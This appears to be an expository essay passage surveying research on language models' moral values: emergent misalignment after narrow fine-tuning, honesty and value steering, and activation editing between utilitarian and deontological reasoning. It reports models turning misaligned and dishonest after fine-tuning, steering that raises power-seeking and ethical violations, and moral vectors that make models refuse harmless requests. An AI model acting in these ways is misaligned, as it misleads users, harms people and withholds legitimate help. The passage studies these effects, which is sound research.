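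Emergent misalignment may leave a model's moral concepts mostly intact. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. They then steered it with an honesty direction taken from the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, both higher than before the fine-tuning.

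The old direction still affected honesty, so fine-tuning had apparently not rearranged that distinction much, but it had changed the model's tendency to give dishonest answers. Steering repaired only part of the wider damage, since 24.2 per cent of answers remained misaligned with one version and 20.8 per cent with the other.

The size of these effects also depends on how researchers measure them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the usual measure can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and it can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, but the experiments show that a developer can't assume that examples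 from one domain will change behaviour only in that domain.

### Stating a principle

A developer can write down the values a model should have instead of relying only on examples. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains the values it wants and the reasons for them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. A model still learns such principles through training on text and feedback, which adjusts its weights, even when a principle is worded like part of a rule. The trained model might apply the principle as written, or it might learn a prototype or a set of exemplars from the cases used to teach it.

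Developers and users can also put a principle in the prompt. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested GPT models as possible aids to legal decisions, using the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, and found that the models' choices differed markedly from people's. The published version, whose abstract Alvin Roth (2026) reprints in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, also covers four models from other companies.

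The researchers instructed the models to decide based on either overall consequences (utilitarian) or duties and prohibitions (deontological). GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 was strongly utilitarian and essentially ignored the deontological instruction. o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance the two approaches when asked to. Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral NeMo kept a strong utilitarian bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's decisions.

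o3-mini's answers are what one might expect from a model that can apply one rule at a time. A weighted sum would make balance easy, since the model could give some weight to consequences and some to duties. But a model could use weighted sums in its ordinary judgments and still be bad at adjusting the weights on request. GPT-4's answers show a different limit, because an instruction in the prompt may have little effect when training has already produced a strong tendency.

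Values learned in training also work partly differently inside models from values requested in a prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include benevolence, power and tradition. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritize a particular value. For each value, they compared the average activations for answers that did and did not express it, which gave them a trained direction and a prompted direction.

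The two directions overlapped, and steering with either made models express the value more. To see what was distinctive about each direction, the researchers removed the part of it that lay along the other. The table shows how much steering with the remainder raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a six-point values questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Whole direction | Part at right angles to the other |
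|---|---|---|
| Trained value | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted value | 2.21 | 1.62 |

Removing the overlap therefore eliminated most of the trained direction's effect but left much of the prompted direction's effect. The rest of each prompted direction was similar across values, and strengthening it made the model follow unrelated translation instructions better. Asking a model to value benevolence seems to make it more benevolent and more obedient. A developer who tests an edit only by prompting may overestimate how benevolent the model will be without the prompt.

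The researchers also used automated descriptions to interpret individual neurons, the small computing units within a layer. For achievement, neurons specific to the trained value responded to text about personal projects, effort and setbacks, even if it did not name the value. Neurons specific to prompted values more often responded to definitions and keywords. This suggests that trained values draw on a wider range of typical situations, though these situations could be parts of a prototype or reminders of particular cases.

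### Editing activations directly

Researchers can also change a model's values while it runs, without new training or instructions. *Where Paths Split* introduces Convergent-Divergent Routing, a method for finding places inside a model where utilitarian and deontological reasoning share a path and then separate. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) first used linear probes to find attention heads that carried information about both frameworks. They then found neurons that received this information but were associated with only one framework, and blocked the signal to those associated with the unwanted framework.

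The researchers tested the method on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. After each one, they had the model name the framework it was using and compared the probabilities it assigned to "utilitarianism" and "deontology". The table gives the average share for utilitarianism as a percentage.

| Model | No edit | Utilitarian setting | Deontological setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 62 | 84 | 20 |
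| Vicuna-7B | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58 | 89 | 16 |

The deontological setting worked in all three models, but the utilitarian setting made Vicuna less utilitarian. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response and link it to weaker separation between the two frameworks in that model. So blocking what looks like a single pathway can also disrupt the value a researcher wants to strengthen.

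For finer control, the researchers found a direction for each framework, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. They then made the smallest change to the activation, h, that would give

(d − u) · h = (1/k) × log(deontological weight / utilitarian weight)

where k is a positive constant that sets the scale. With equal weights, the logarithm is zero, so the method moves the activation until it scores the same on both directions. With a larger utilitarian weight, the right-hand side becomes negative and the activation moves towards u. In Llama, a setting of 60 per cent utilitarian produced an average of 62 per cent, and no setting missed by more than five points. In Vicuna, 80 per cent produced about 94.

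Putting the desired weights in the prompt worked much less well. When the researchers asked Llama to be 70 per cent utilitarian, its average was 91 per cent; when they asked for 40, it was 10. Like o3-mini in the study of instructed principles, the model mostly chose one side instead of balancing the two. Editing activations allowed finer adjustment, but a share of 60 per cent is an average over dilemmas. It doesn't show that consequences had 60 per cent of the weight in any particular verdict.

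The measure of success also favours the method, because Yuan and colleagues selected neurons by how closely their weights matched the output direction for words such as "deontology", then judged the edit mainly by how likely the model was to produce those words. The edit could have changed the name the model gives its reasoning more than the reasoning itself. They report that human evaluation and a second set of dilemmas support the method. A stricter test would hide the frameworks' names and check whether verdicts change when more lives are at stake or when an act breaks a promise.

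The side effects on general ability were negligible in most settings, but Vicuna and Yi lost noticeably more when the researchers pushed them strongly towards deontology. Han and colleagues also found that stronger steering made models express the chosen value more but score worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They therefore used the greatest strength that lowered the score by fewer than five points.

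Such tests can miss unwanted changes in a model's moral judgments. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method called Adaptive Moral Fusion, illustrates steering with a model that refuses a request but still weighs its benefits. Adding a moral vector makes the model refuse immediately. That may be desirable for a dangerous request, but the same vector could make a model refuse to help with a surprise party. To detect this, researchers would need to test the edit on harmless deceptions as well as harmful ones.

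Han and colleagues checked one kind of moral side effect. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choices in text-based games, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The edits affected choices well outside the questionnaire used to tune them. Changing a rule about one kind of act would probably not have such broad effects, but changing a direction that influences many concepts could, whether the model represents those concepts as rules, prototypes or exemplars.
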